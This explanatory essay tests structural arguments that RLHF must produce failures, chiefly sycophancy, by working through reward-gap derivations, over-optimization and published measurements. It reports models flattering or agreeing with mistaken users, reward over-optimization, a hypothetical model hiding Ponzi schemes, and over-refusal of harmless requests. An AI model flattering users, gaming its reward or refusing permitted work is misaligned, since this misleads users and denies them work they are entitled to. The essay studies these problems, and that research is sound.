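# Testing arguments that a training objective must produce a failure

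## What a structural argument claims and how it can be tested

A structural argument about artificial intelligence is a claim, made before anyone has looked at a trained model, that the form of the training objective or training data must produce a particular failure. The best-known example is that a language model trained on human approval must learn to flatter people, because people approve of flattery. Another is that a model trained to imitate people can never become more skilled than the people it imitates.

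Whether structural arguments are right affects how developers should respond to a failure. If training on approval inevitably produces flattery, better raters or clearer instructions won't fix it, and developers need a different method. If the flattery comes from what one group of raters happened to like, new instructions may be enough. People who agree that "training on approval produces flattery" can still disagree about what to do, because the statement is compatible with both explanations.

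### How developers train a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers begin by training it on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. At each position they take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and compute

loss = −log(probability of the actual next token)

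A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The average over all the text is the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower it. This produces a model that continues text, which is different from answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at this stage. When asked to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model names George W. Bush and then continues with text about governors, executive orders and plant breeders' rights.

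The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. It uses the same loss, but the text now consists of prompts paired with good responses, and developers compute the loss only on the responses. Lowering this loss reduces the KL divergence between the distribution of the examples and that of the model's output. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when the two match. The argument about imitation starts from the fact that the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of the examples exactly, including their mistakes.

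The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the method that became standard and used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors and began with supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts with written demonstrations. The contractors also ranked several of the model's outputs for each of another 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning itself used 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

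What replaces the humans in that last step is a reward model, a second network that gives each response a single score. Its training usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which turns the scores r of two responses A and B into a probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Only differences between scores affect these probabilities. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The reasons for a choice are not scored separately, so raters' preferences for accuracy and for neat paragraphs are combined in the same number.

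During reinforcement learning the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this can drag the model a long way from sensible text, so developers subtract a KL penalty:

maximize: average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ base model)

"Base model" here means the model before this stage. The larger β is, the closer the new model stays to the base model and the less freedom it has to increase reward. Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without further training, by sampling N responses, scoring them all, and keeping the best. Lowering β and raising N both increase optimization pressure, which is the strength of the push towards high reward and away from the base model.

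Training has become more complex since InstructGPT. Lambert describes leading models by 2026 as going through many rounds of training, a growing share of which is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a maths problem or runs the code. Some laboratories train separate specialist models and then merge their skills into one model. An argument from the form of one objective therefore covers only one part of a model's training, and other stages may strengthen or remove the behaviour it predicts.

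### Three meanings of "fixed point"

Alignment writers sometimes call a predicted failure the "fixed point" of training. The phrase sounds mathematical and final, and it covers three different things.

Most often it means the optimum, the behaviour that would score best if training were perfect. For the RLHF objective above, the optimum has an exact formula. Each response y to a prompt x gets the probability

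π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_base is the base model's probability and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words: take the base model's habits and tilt them towards reward, more steeply the smaller β is. One can work this out on paper without training anything. That is the appeal of it, and also the weak spot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, build their analysis of flattery on this formula, and they state the idealizations plainly: a reward model fitted to infinite data, and exact optimization. Real training has neither.

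A second meaning is the point where training stops changing the model, but there may be no such point. Deep learning theorists typically assume that training converges to one, yet Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022), in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, note that in practice the weights of neural networks often oscillate indefinitely. The networks' behaviour can still be steady. Developers also don't wait for the weights to stop changing. In supervised fine-tuning, for instance, they often save several versions during training and keep the one that does best on a separate evaluation.

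In mathematics, a fixed point is a state that a repeated process maps to itself, so it requires a process whose output becomes its next input. The clearest theory of this comes from performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict. In the standard example, a traffic service predicts an empty road, so drivers switch to it and the road fills up. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call a model stable if retraining it on the data it brought about gives the same model. They compare stable points to echo chambers. At a stable point, the data provide no evidence against the model, though a better one may exist.

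A retraining process can have an optimum but no fixed point. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) repeats a small example from the field's founding paper, in which a model predicts a single number θ between 0 and 1. If θ is above 1/2, the outcome is 0; otherwise it is 1. The loss is the squared error, so the best available prediction is 1/2, with a loss of 1/4. If 1/2 is deployed, the outcome is 1, so retraining moves the prediction to 1. The outcome is then 0, so retraining moves the prediction to 0, and it alternates between 0 and 1 forever, with the largest possible error every time. Farina and Perdomo show that a suitable random mixture of models is always stable in a wider sense, but there may be no single stable model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give conditions that guarantee convergence. The loss must be strongly convex (roughly bowl-shaped)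 in the model's parameters, and the world must react only weakly to the model. Large neural networks don't meet the first condition.

RLHF can also be repeated. Ouyang and colleagues point out that one can collect comparisons on the latest model, train a new reward model and repeat the process, although most of their own comparisons came from the supervised stage. Anyone who claims a fixed point in this sense has to say which training loop they mean.

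Even a real fixed point needn't be fixed in the everyday sense. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses GRPO, the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, in the case where a checker gives each answer a 1 or a 0. Suppose that the base model gets a question right with probability p₀. If each round of training finds its exact optimum, the success rate p after one round determines the rate after the next:

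p_next = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) × e^(−1/(β√(p(1 − p) + ε))))

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Under mild assumptions, the success rate settles at a fixed point that is always above p₀. The mathematics is rigorous, but a developer can still choose where the rate settles by changing the KL penalty β or the base model's success rate p₀. When p₀ is 20% and β is 1, the rate settles at about 68%. Doubling β lowers this to 41%. With β still doubled, starting from a base model that succeeds 40% of the time raises it to 66%.

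### Five links between an objective and a failure

A public library might train a model to answer help-desk questions. Volunteers would pick the better of two replies to each question, and the library would run RLHF on their choices. A critic could object that the model must become long-winded because people mistake length for effort.

The critic is right only if five things hold. The volunteers must in fact tend to choose longer answers. The model that scores best under those choices must be long-winded. Training must produce a model close to that one. The habit must carry over from the practice questions to the ones that patrons ask. And the model must not have been long-winded before the volunteers arrived.

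The library can measure directly what the volunteers reward, though arguments often omit this step. It can write two hundred pairs of replies with the same content, pad one reply in each pair, and count how often the padded one wins. If it wins half the time, the volunteers don't favor padding and the argument fails. The library should then put the same pairs through the reward model, since a reward model trained on limited data can learn a preference that the volunteers don't have, or miss one that they do. Shapira and colleagues test for flattery this way. For each prompt, they generate 64 responses that agree with a mistaken user and 64 that correct the mistake, then compare the scores.

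Suppose the volunteers really do prefer long replies, and the reward model gives long replies one extra point. The predicted optimum follows only partly, because it also depends on β and the base model. If 30% of the base model's replies are long, the formula for the optimum gives a model that writes long replies 54% of the time at β = 1 and 76% at β = 0.5. Only a β of around 0.1 gives a model that practically always writes them. If the base model never wrote long replies, the optimum wouldn't either. The shape of the volunteers' preference matters as well. If they like replies of up to 150 words and get impatient after that, the optimum is near 150 words, not the endless replies the critic predicts. Checking this link is mostly algebra, but it requires the measured reward, not just a guess at its general direction.

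Varying the optimization pressure can show whether training gets near the optimum, and doing so with best-of-N takes little compute. If long replies always outscored short ones, the share of long replies would rise from 30% to 76% at N = 4 and to over 99% at N = 16. If the actual share stays flat as N grows, some part of the argument is wrong. Reinforcement learning needs a separate check, with several values of β or several stopping points, because the two methods optimize at different rates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared them in an artificial set-up where a "gold-standard" reward model stood in for the human raters, so that the true reward was known. Reinforcement learning had to move the model a greater KL distance from its starting point than best-of-N did, both to raise the true reward and to lower it through over-optimization.

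"Spoiling" here means over-optimization. As optimization pressure rises, the reward model's score keeps climbing, while real quality typically improves, peaks and then declines. A failure may therefore be absent from a lightly trained model and present in a heavily trained one, so testing at one level of pressure can't establish whether the failure occurs at the other.

A habit learned in training may not carry over to other kinds of prompts, so it has to be tested on prompts unlike those in training. The library's volunteers judged answers to questions about the catalogue, so a test could check whether the model also rambles when a patron asks about a fine or wants a letter drafted. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could follow instructions about computer code and sometimes in other languages, though its fine-tuning data contained very little of either. But how well a behaviour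 carries over varies with the training method. Lambert describes a 2025 experiment by Chu and colleagues in which a model learned to navigate city streets with directions such as "north" and "east", and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. With the changed directions, its accuracy per step was 80.8% before training, 91.8% after reinforcement learning and 1.3% after supervised fine-tuning.

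The last link, that the blamed stage caused the failure, is easy to overlook. Perhaps 60% of the model's replies were already long when the volunteers started, because whoever wrote the demonstrations liked long replies. If the figure is still 60% afterwards, the critic has found a real fault but blamed the wrong stage. Researchers can check this by giving the model the same prompts before and after each stage. However, a model trained only on text prediction doesn't answer questions unless the prompt sets up a question-and-answer format, and the choice of format can itself affect the length of the answers.

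Another way to test the whole chain is to change a single input and retrain. The library could ask half its volunteers to choose the reply they'd want if they were in a hurry, leave the other half's instructions unchanged, and train one model on each group's choices, keeping everything else the same. This is expensive, but it's the most direct test of whether the outcome was fixed. An argument that a failure is built into the objective should at least hold up when raters are told to watch for that failure, which is the simplest countermeasure.

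Few people run the controlled version of this test, and the uncontrolled version is at best suggestive. In 2023 several chat models refused harmless requests because of single words. Meta's Llama 2, for example, was notorious for refusing to explain how to "kill" a Linux process (stop a running program). Users blamed "too much RLHF". Lambert instead attributes the refusals to the developers' guidelines for the training data and the instructions given to the deployed models, and says the accepted remedy is to change the data. Such refusals became less common while RLHF stayed in use, which is consistent with Lambert's explanation, but too many other things changed in the same years for this to settle the question.

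### "Must", "tends to" and "can"

People state structural arguments in three strengths, and slide between them. The difference matters because each one needs different evidence against it.

The weakest claim is that a training objective can produce a failure. One model that became long-winded because it was trained on volunteers' choices is enough to establish it. Refuting it would take a proof of impossibility, though a long, honest search that finds no example makes the claim less interesting.

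The claim that training "tends to" make replies longer is about what usually happens with ordinary raters, instructions and amounts of training. A single concise model doesn't refute it, but a series of ordinary training runs in which replies don't get longer on average would. The claim needs a definition of "ordinary", because a tendency that appears with hurried volunteer raters may disappear with more careful ones.

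A claim that an objective "must" produce a failure should be the easiest kind to refute, because it takes only one model trained on that objective, under real pressure, that doesn't have the failure. In practice, the critic can usually avoid refutation by narrowing the claim. If the library's volunteers were told to value brevity and the model is concise, the critic can answer that this was a different reward, and that the argument was always about raters who favour length. That reply is fair, but it changes the claim from "approval training must produce long-winded models" to "approval training on choices that favour length pushes towards length". The new claim is close to a restatement of how RLHF works, and it leaves the library free to change the choices. An experiment can't refute a valid theorem of this conditional kind, but it can show that the condition fails for real raters, or that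 real training never comes near the optimum the theorem describes.

Over-optimization shows how claims of different strength can be confused. Lambert calls it "fundamental and unavoidable with RLHF" because the reward is only a learned proxy for what people want. The same chapter lists ways to reduce it, including larger models and ensembles of reward models. Both can be true if "unavoidable" describes what happens as optimization pressure grows without limit. A developer can avoid most of the damage by stopping when true quality peaks, but needs an independent measure of quality to find that point. Not every obvious remedy works. For example, in the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a KL penalty raised the reward model's score at a given distance from the starting model but did not measurably improve the true reward.

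## Approval training and sycophancy: the derivation and its first tests

Sycophancy, in research on language models, means agreeing with users or praising them when the facts or good judgment call for correction. The worry that approval training leads to it predates ChatGPT. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), Cotra asked readers to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can't tell a good business plan from one that only sounds good, so an applicant who will do anything to please the child can pass every interview. Cotra called such applicants Sycophants and compared human evaluators to the child, because they sometimes approve of bad behaviour that looks good on the surface. A financial-advice model that earns approval when its customers make a lot of money might learn to put them into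 Ponzi schemes. Withdrawing approval once somebody notices the schemes might make the model honest, or might teach it to hide them.

Cotra's applicants also included Saints, who please the child by really helping, and Schemers, who play along for their own purposes. Cotra thought training could produce any of these types. Optimists and pessimists disagreed about which one training would find most easily.

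*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues, 2022) measured something much narrower. Users introduced themselves, stated a view and asked a multiple-choice question, and the paper tested whether the model picked the answer that matched the view. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) credits the hypothesis that flaws in human preferences cause such behaviour to Cotra and to Perez and colleagues. The hypothesis stayed informal until 2026, when Shapira and colleagues worked out what would have to be true of the preferences for them to have this effect.

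### The condition for amplification

The derivation starts from the optimum of RLHF, but its β is the inverse of the β in the usual objective. Each response's base probability is therefore multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward, and a large β means strong optimization pressure.

Now take any behaviour g that one can score. For sycophancy, g is 1 if the user has signalled a false belief and the response endorses it, and 0 otherwise. The optimal model writes the base model's responses with new weights, so its average of g is the base model's average of g × e^(βr), divided by Z, and Z is just the base model's average of e^(βr). Subtracting the old average of g leaves a covariance, which is Theorem 1 of the paper:

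new rate − old rate = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is computed over the base model's own responses. If responses that show the behaviour tend to have higher exponentiated reward than those that don't, the covariance is positive and training makes the behaviour more common. If the covariance is negative, training makes the behaviour rarer. The same algebra applies to behaviours other than flattery, such as swearing, long replies and telling the truth.

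When the behaviour is either present or absent, the formula becomes easier to read:

new rate − old rate = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the base model's responses that agree with the mistaken user, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over correcting ones. The sign of m₁ − m₀ determines the direction of the change. The factor p(1 − p) affects the size of the change, and it peaks at 0.25 when the base model agrees half the time and is close to zero when the model almost never agrees.

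Under weak pressure e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the exponentials drop out:

new rate − old rate ≈ β × p(1 − p) × reward gap

The reward gap is the average reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting responses to the same prompt. Light training increases sycophancy when the gap is positive and reduces it when the gap is negative.

### A preference of 55 to 45

Suppose that raters see an agreeing reply and a correcting reply to a user who is wrong, and choose the agreeing one 55 times out of 100. Under the Bradley-Terry model the reward gap is ln(55/45), or 0.20. To keep the arithmetic simple, let all agreeing replies have the same reward, and all correcting replies too. At β = 5, each agreeing reply gains a factor of e^(5 × 0.20), about 2.7, relative to each correcting one. A base model that agrees 30% of the time then moves to

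0.3 × 2.7 / (0.3 × 2.7 + 0.7) ≈ 54%

The table gives the optimum for other starting points and pressures.

| Base model agrees | Raters' choice (agree–correct) | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 55–45 | 34% | 54% | 96% |
| 30% | 45–55 | 26% | 14% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 55–45 | 1.2% | 2.7% | 36% |

If ten raters in a hundred change their minds, the model's agreement rate at β = 5 falls from 54% to 14%, even though the objective, the algorithm and the KL penalty stay the same. With raters split evenly, the rate would stay at 30% at any β. So the theorem shows only that if agreement earns a higher reward, the optimum agrees more than the base model did. The claim that "training on approval produces sycophancy" omits this condition, which could be false.

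The bottom row of the table shows the influence of p(1 − p). A base model that strongly favors the correct answer, agreeing with a mistaken user only 1% of the time, barely changes at β = 5. Shapira and colleagues conclude that such confidence effectively eliminates the effect, which is right at moderate pressure. But the same model agrees 36% of the time at β = 20, so confidence only raises the pressure needed to produce the effect.

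Best-of-N sampling has its own formula, which is exact and does not assume idealized training. Let U be the share of the base model's responses that score no higher than a given response. The change in a behaviour is N times its covariance with U^(N−1). The formula uses only the ranks of the scores, so if every agreeing reply outscored every correcting one, agreement would rise just as fast with N whether the gap was 0.20 or 2. In practice, scores vary a lot within each group, so small gaps have less effect. Even so, best-of-N is a better guide to the direction in which a behaviour would change than to how far reinforcement learning would change it.

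### When most raters favour agreement and the gap is still negative

When replies within a group differ in quality, knowing which side wins more comparisons isn't enough to determine the reward gap. Shapira and colleagues instead use what they call the mixed-pair bias statistic. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting reply, they convert the share of raters who would pick the agreeing reply to log-odds, then average over the pairs. A 55–45 win counts as +0.20 and a 1–99 loss as −4.60. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly and the comparisons are unlimited, the statistic equals the reward gap.

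Because log-odds give lopsided preferences so much weight, a few large losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies are pleasant, and raters prefer them to a correction 60% of the time. The other one in ten is so grovelling that raters prefer it only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the statistic is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so light training makes the model a little less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist however large the majority for agreement is.

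In this case, though, the improvement lasts only until β reaches about 0.1. Beyond that, training removes the grovelling, but pleasant, agreeing replies become more common. At β = 5, a model that initially agreed 30% of the time agrees 75% of the time.

Agreement can also rise at first and then fall as training gets heavier. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1 and every correction scores 0, except for one brilliant correction in a hundred that scores 3. From a base of 30%, agreement rises to 49% at β = 1. Past about β = 2.25, the brilliant corrections push agreement below its base, and at β = 5 it is 0.2%. A developer who extrapolates from a lightly trained model can therefore be wrong even about whether heavier training will raise or lower agreement.

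Raters' choices may also not fit the Bradley-Terry model, which requires the log-odds of preferring A to C to equal the log-odds of preferring A to B plus those of preferring B to C. Shapira and colleagues construct four replies for which the bias statistic is +0.32 but the best-fitting reward has a gap of −0.07. They also prove that if all the win rates lie between δ and 1 − δ, the gap is positive whenever the statistic exceeds ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting the raters' choices on mixed pairs. With win rates between 10% and 90%, a 55–45 tilt is guaranteed to produce a positive gap only if the average error is below about 1.8 percentage points. The reward may still favour agreement when the error is larger.

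Shapira and colleagues offer two possible reasons why raters would lean towards agreement. An agreeable reply may feel kinder, even to a rater who knows the user is wrong, or the rater may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

### Measured reward gaps

Shapira and colleagues looked for the gap in three public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. They used questions about trivia and common misconceptions from a test set built by Sharma and colleagues. Each prompt included either a hint, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or a follow-up in which the user doubts the model's first answer ("Are you sure?"). On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, replies that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than replies that didn't.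 This share was slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" follow-ups and similar across the three reward models.

These reward models, all trained on human approval, encouraged an error on many prompts, but on most prompts they gave the higher score to correcting the user.

The researchers then sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N with a different language model writing the replies. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative gap. This is good evidence for the derivation, since the gap was measured on one model's replies and predicted the direction of the change for another's. It is equally good evidence against the unconditional claim, because the same selection method with the same reward model increased sycophancy on some prompts and reduced it on others.

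The size of the gap is less certain than its role. The replies used to measure it were generated with one system prompt to support the user's stance and never admit that it could be wrong, and another to put accuracy first. Replies written under the first prompt may simply sound warmer and more assured. The researchers raise this problem themselves but didn't control for length or sentiment. One of their example prompts is "What is your favorite color?" with the hint "Blue", where it's hard to say what a correction would be. Deployed systems also often use much larger reward models than these.

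In the only comparison for reinforcement learning, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with PPO, the algorithm most associated with RLHF, was more sycophantic than the supervised model it started from. That is the predicted direction if the reward favoured agreement. But Shapira and colleagues used a public checkpoint rather than training a model against the reward models they had measured. And if most prompts do have a negative gap, the overall rise in sycophancy needs an explanation. The positive gaps may be larger, the base model may be less certain on the prompts with positive gaps, or the checkpoint may have been trained with a different reward. One before-and-after comparison isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

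### What raters and a commercial reward model preferred

Three years earlier, Sharma and colleagues had analyzed the human choices directly. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset of human comparisons, and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these labels predicted the raters' choices on unseen pairs with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

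Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which response was chosen, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also raised a response's chance of being chosen. No single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points, so a 55 to 45 split is realistic for a preference of this kind. However, the regression covers users in general, most of whom may not have been wrong about anything, while the bias statistic covers only mistaken users.

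To test replies to mistaken users, Sharma and colleagues assembled 266 misconceptions and scored replies with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. That model had learned helpfulness from human judgments and harmlessness from AI judgments. A persuasive sycophantic reply scored higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time, though this comparison favored the sycophantic replies because the researchers had picked each one as the best of 4,096. Against a correction that explained why the user was wrong, the sycophantic reply usually scored lower, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time. The reward gap therefore depends on how the model corrects people. If a base model corrects people curtly, training rewards it more for replacing correction with flattery.

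Optimizing against this reward model gave mixed results on three measures, which were feedback sycophancy (praise for a text shifts with the user's stated opinion of it), answer sycophancy (answers shift towards the user's guess) and mimicry (the model repeats a user's mistake). Best-of-N with N up to 32, applied to an earlier Claude model, reduced answer sycophancy and mimicry. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, feedback sycophancy and mimicry increased. Mimicry moved in opposite directions under the same reward model, but the two experiments used different starting models and prompts, and the covariance in Theorem 1 depends on both.

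Sharma and colleagues also began each conversation shown to the Claude 2 reward model with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees to give them. With this addition, best-of-N sampling gave consistently less sycophantic replies, without new raters or retraining. So the reward model could already tell truthful replies from flattering ones better than its ordinary scores suggested.

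A reward model can reduce sycophancy and still leave much of it. In another experiment, the researchers prompted a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 replies to each misconception and kept the one that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen replies were still sycophantic. With an ideal reward model that always ranks truthful replies first, the figure was about 25%, presumably because in those cases none of the 4,096 replies corrected the user.

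### Was the sycophancy there before RLHF?

Sycophancy is easy to find in finished products. Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the chat version of Llama 2. When challenged, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. A tentative wrong suggestion from the user cut accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. When the user asked for an analysis of a famous poem but credited it to the wrong poet, the assistants often went along with the error, even though each could name the right poet when asked.

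Newer models are sycophantic too. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, including when the actions were deceptive or illegal. In its experiments with 2,405 participants, even one conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict.

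Surveys of finished assistants can't show which training stage caused their sycophancy. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023), the announcement of the Sharma paper, describes sycophancy as "a general behavior of RLHF models", while the same sentence in the published paper has "AI assistants". The later wording is safer because all five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the survey had nothing to compare them with. The paper does report that sycophancy was already present when Claude 2's reinforcement learning began, and its authors infer that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed. They add that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have trained it out, but this didn't happen.

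Readers have also disagreed about whether a much-cited graph by Perez and colleagues shows that approval training causes sycophancy. *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, a post on a method for adjusting a model's internal activity, cites their paper as finding that larger size and RLHF both increase sycophancy. Others objected that the graph shows very little beyond an effect of size. Sycophancy rose steeply with model size and was already present before any RLHF. Among the largest RLHF-trained models, sycophancy showed no trend with the amount of RLHF, and at 22 billion parameters, more RLHF went with slightly less sycophancy, if anything.

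On this second reading, the sycophancy came from text prediction, because text with a particular slant is usually followed by more text with that slant. The graph is still consistent with a small effect of RLHF, since the base model was among the least sycophantic at the largest size. But if training on raters' approval were the main cause, more of that training should have produced more sycophancy.

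The text-prediction explanation has problems too. *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023) reported results for OpenAI's models on one of the same tests, which covers opinions about language research. A score of 50% means no lean towards the user's view. The base model davinci scored 53.7% and the newer davinci-002 scored 53.5%, and a reader who worked at OpenAI reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. There was no meaningful rise with size. The fine-tuned models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were clearly sycophantic. Text-davinci-001 was much less sycophantic than text-davinci-002, although the post's plot lists both under the same training method, so the listed method doesn't explain the difference.

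Readers of the post tried to reconcile the two sets of results. One of the Perez paper's authors wondered whether the rerun had averaged probabilities where the original had counted which answer was more likely, but recomputing the scores the other way made little difference. Adding a phrase from Anthropic's prompt format moved the scores inconsistently, and by a few points at most. Another reader suspected that Anthropic's zero-step model had already been tuned to act like a polite assistant. Someone else quoted Perez's answer to the same question from an earlier exchange, and the reader who had suspected this then called the result "pretty odd". The remaining possible explanation is that base models differ because their training texts differ, since people mostly agree with each other on some websites and mostly argue on others.

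This comparison is harder with newer models because text collected from the web since late 2023 contains large numbers of ChatGPT conversations. If RLHF made ChatGPT sycophantic, a base model trained on that text can learn sycophancy from pretraining alone. Researchers who then found no change during RLHF would conclude that approval training hadn't caused the sycophancy, even though it had caused it in the earlier model whose conversations the base model learned from.

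### Penalizing agreement

If the trouble is a reward gap, the obvious remedy is to subtract it. Shapira and colleagues ask which model stays closest, in KL divergence, to the ordinary RLHF optimum while agreeing with mistaken users no more often than the base model did. Their Theorem 6 gives a single answer. Run the same training, but on prompts that contain a false belief take a penalty λ off the reward of every agreeing response:

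λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀))

With raters at 55–45, the penalty is 0.20, equal to the gap, and the model that had risen from 30% to 54% at β = 5 returns to exactly 30%. With raters at 45–55, the penalty is zero and the model keeps its improvement to 14%. The correction removes the increase caused by approval training but does not reduce the base model's original 30%.

To apply the penalty, the developer also needs a detector that recognizes both explicit and implied agreement, and has to know which users are mistaken. Training against a detector can teach the model to exploit the detector's errors. Shapira and colleagues point out most of these problems but didn't test the penalty.

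Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already built a rougher version in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a reward model's internal activity as input, to tell sycophantic replies from others. A probe trained only on opinion questions would have counted all agreement as sycophancy, so they added factual questions, where agreeing with a user who was right did not count. They had about 400 labelled examples in all, and at the layer they chose, the probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly. They subtracted the probe's score from the reward, with a weight that kept the original reward dominant, and chose replies by best-of-N.

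To measure the result, they asked for comments on a poem three times, once with no opinion attached, once with "I really like the poem", and once with "I really dislike the poem". GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. In 17.5% of trial cases, it changed its verdict when they swapped the order of the two comments, so they ran every comparison in both orders. They measured sycophancy by how much more often the comments became more positive for users who liked the poem than for users who disliked it.

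Stronger selection with UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on a mixture of human and synthetic comparisons, made the comments more sycophantic, but adding the penalty reversed the trend. This reduction goes further than Theorem 6, which only returns a model to its starting point. The penalty also applied to every prompt, whether or not the user was mistaken. Papadatos and Freedman left its effect on other qualities for later work, so it's unclear how much useful warmth or detail it removed along with the flattery.

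Papadatos and Freedman first tried a different reward model, Starling-RM. Replies selected with its unpenalized reward became less sycophantic as N increased, and the penalty only made sycophancy fall faster. They note that this contradicts what Sharma and colleagues found for the same type of sycophancy. They suggest that Starling-RM, at 7 billion parameters, may have been too small to learn to prefer sycophantic replies, or that it may have avoided a human bias toward them because all its training comparisons were synthetic. They have doubts about the second explanation, since the language model that produced those comparisons itself tended to be sycophantic. Starling-LM, the chat model trained by reinforcement learning on the same reward, was slightly more sycophantic than the model it started from.

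## How rater instructions change what approval training rewards

A penalty corrects the reward after raters have made their choices. Changing the choices would be simpler. In a 2023 discussion under *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, conjectured that this would mostly be enough. Greenblatt had guessed that Meta hadn't bothered to train its Llama 2 chat model against obvious sycophancy, and that the problem would disappear if it did. Another reader, who understood that RLHF tends to make sycophancy worse, asked for the reasoning.

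Greenblatt replied that the sycophancy RLHF causes, at least as measured by Anthropic's test questions, "would mostly go away" if developers told raters to avoid sycophancy, showed them a few good and bad responses, and trained on prompts where a sycophantic answer is likely. Greenblatt reasoned that ordinary people can easily recognise the sycophancy in those questions. Greenblatt thinks the important failures of RLHF come when raters can't identify a bad answer even with an AI's help.

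The derivation in the previous section shows that the instructions and examples have to push the win rate of agreeing replies below half, for instance from 55% to 45%. The choice of prompts matters because a reward model learns about agreement mainly from pairs in which one reply agrees with a mistaken user and the other corrects them. If the model writing the replies agrees 30% of the time, 42% of randomly drawn pairs are of this kind. If it agrees 2% of the time, only 4% are, so even the best-instructed raters have few such pairs to compare.

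Greenblatt also doubted that raters were rewarding flattery. A reward model might learn to give high scores to whatever sounds like a normal assistant, and the assistants people quote on the internet are sycophantic. In that case, the extra sycophancy would be a side effect of RLHF, and a few hundred targeted comparisons might remove it.

Greenblatt then proposed a standard for anyone who argues that human feedback is failing. They should show that raters with AI assistance don't notice the bad behaviour, and that obvious countermeasures, such as telling raters to look out for it, don't fix it. This standard is fair for the claim that approval training *must* produce a failure, but too strict for the claim that it *tends to*. Developers have to know about a failure and want to prevent it before they warn raters, so a failure that one sentence of instructions would fix can still reach many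 users before the instructions are changed.

In one relevant experiment, raised later in the discussion, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 directly on the non-sycophantic answers to multiple-choice questions, and its sycophancy fell to a very low level. Greenblatt replied that this matched the core claim, which was that blatant sycophancy is easy to remove. But the researchers had picked the right answers themselves, so the result doesn't show which answers raters would pick when given instructions.

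### Do raters prefer agreement?

Instructions can correct raters' preference for agreement only if raters have one. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) looked for this preference in three public datasets of human comparisons. Agreement is often right, as when a user says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, so the researchers had a language model label each user's claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on. The model also placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its labels matched those of a human majority on 92% of 299 test items.

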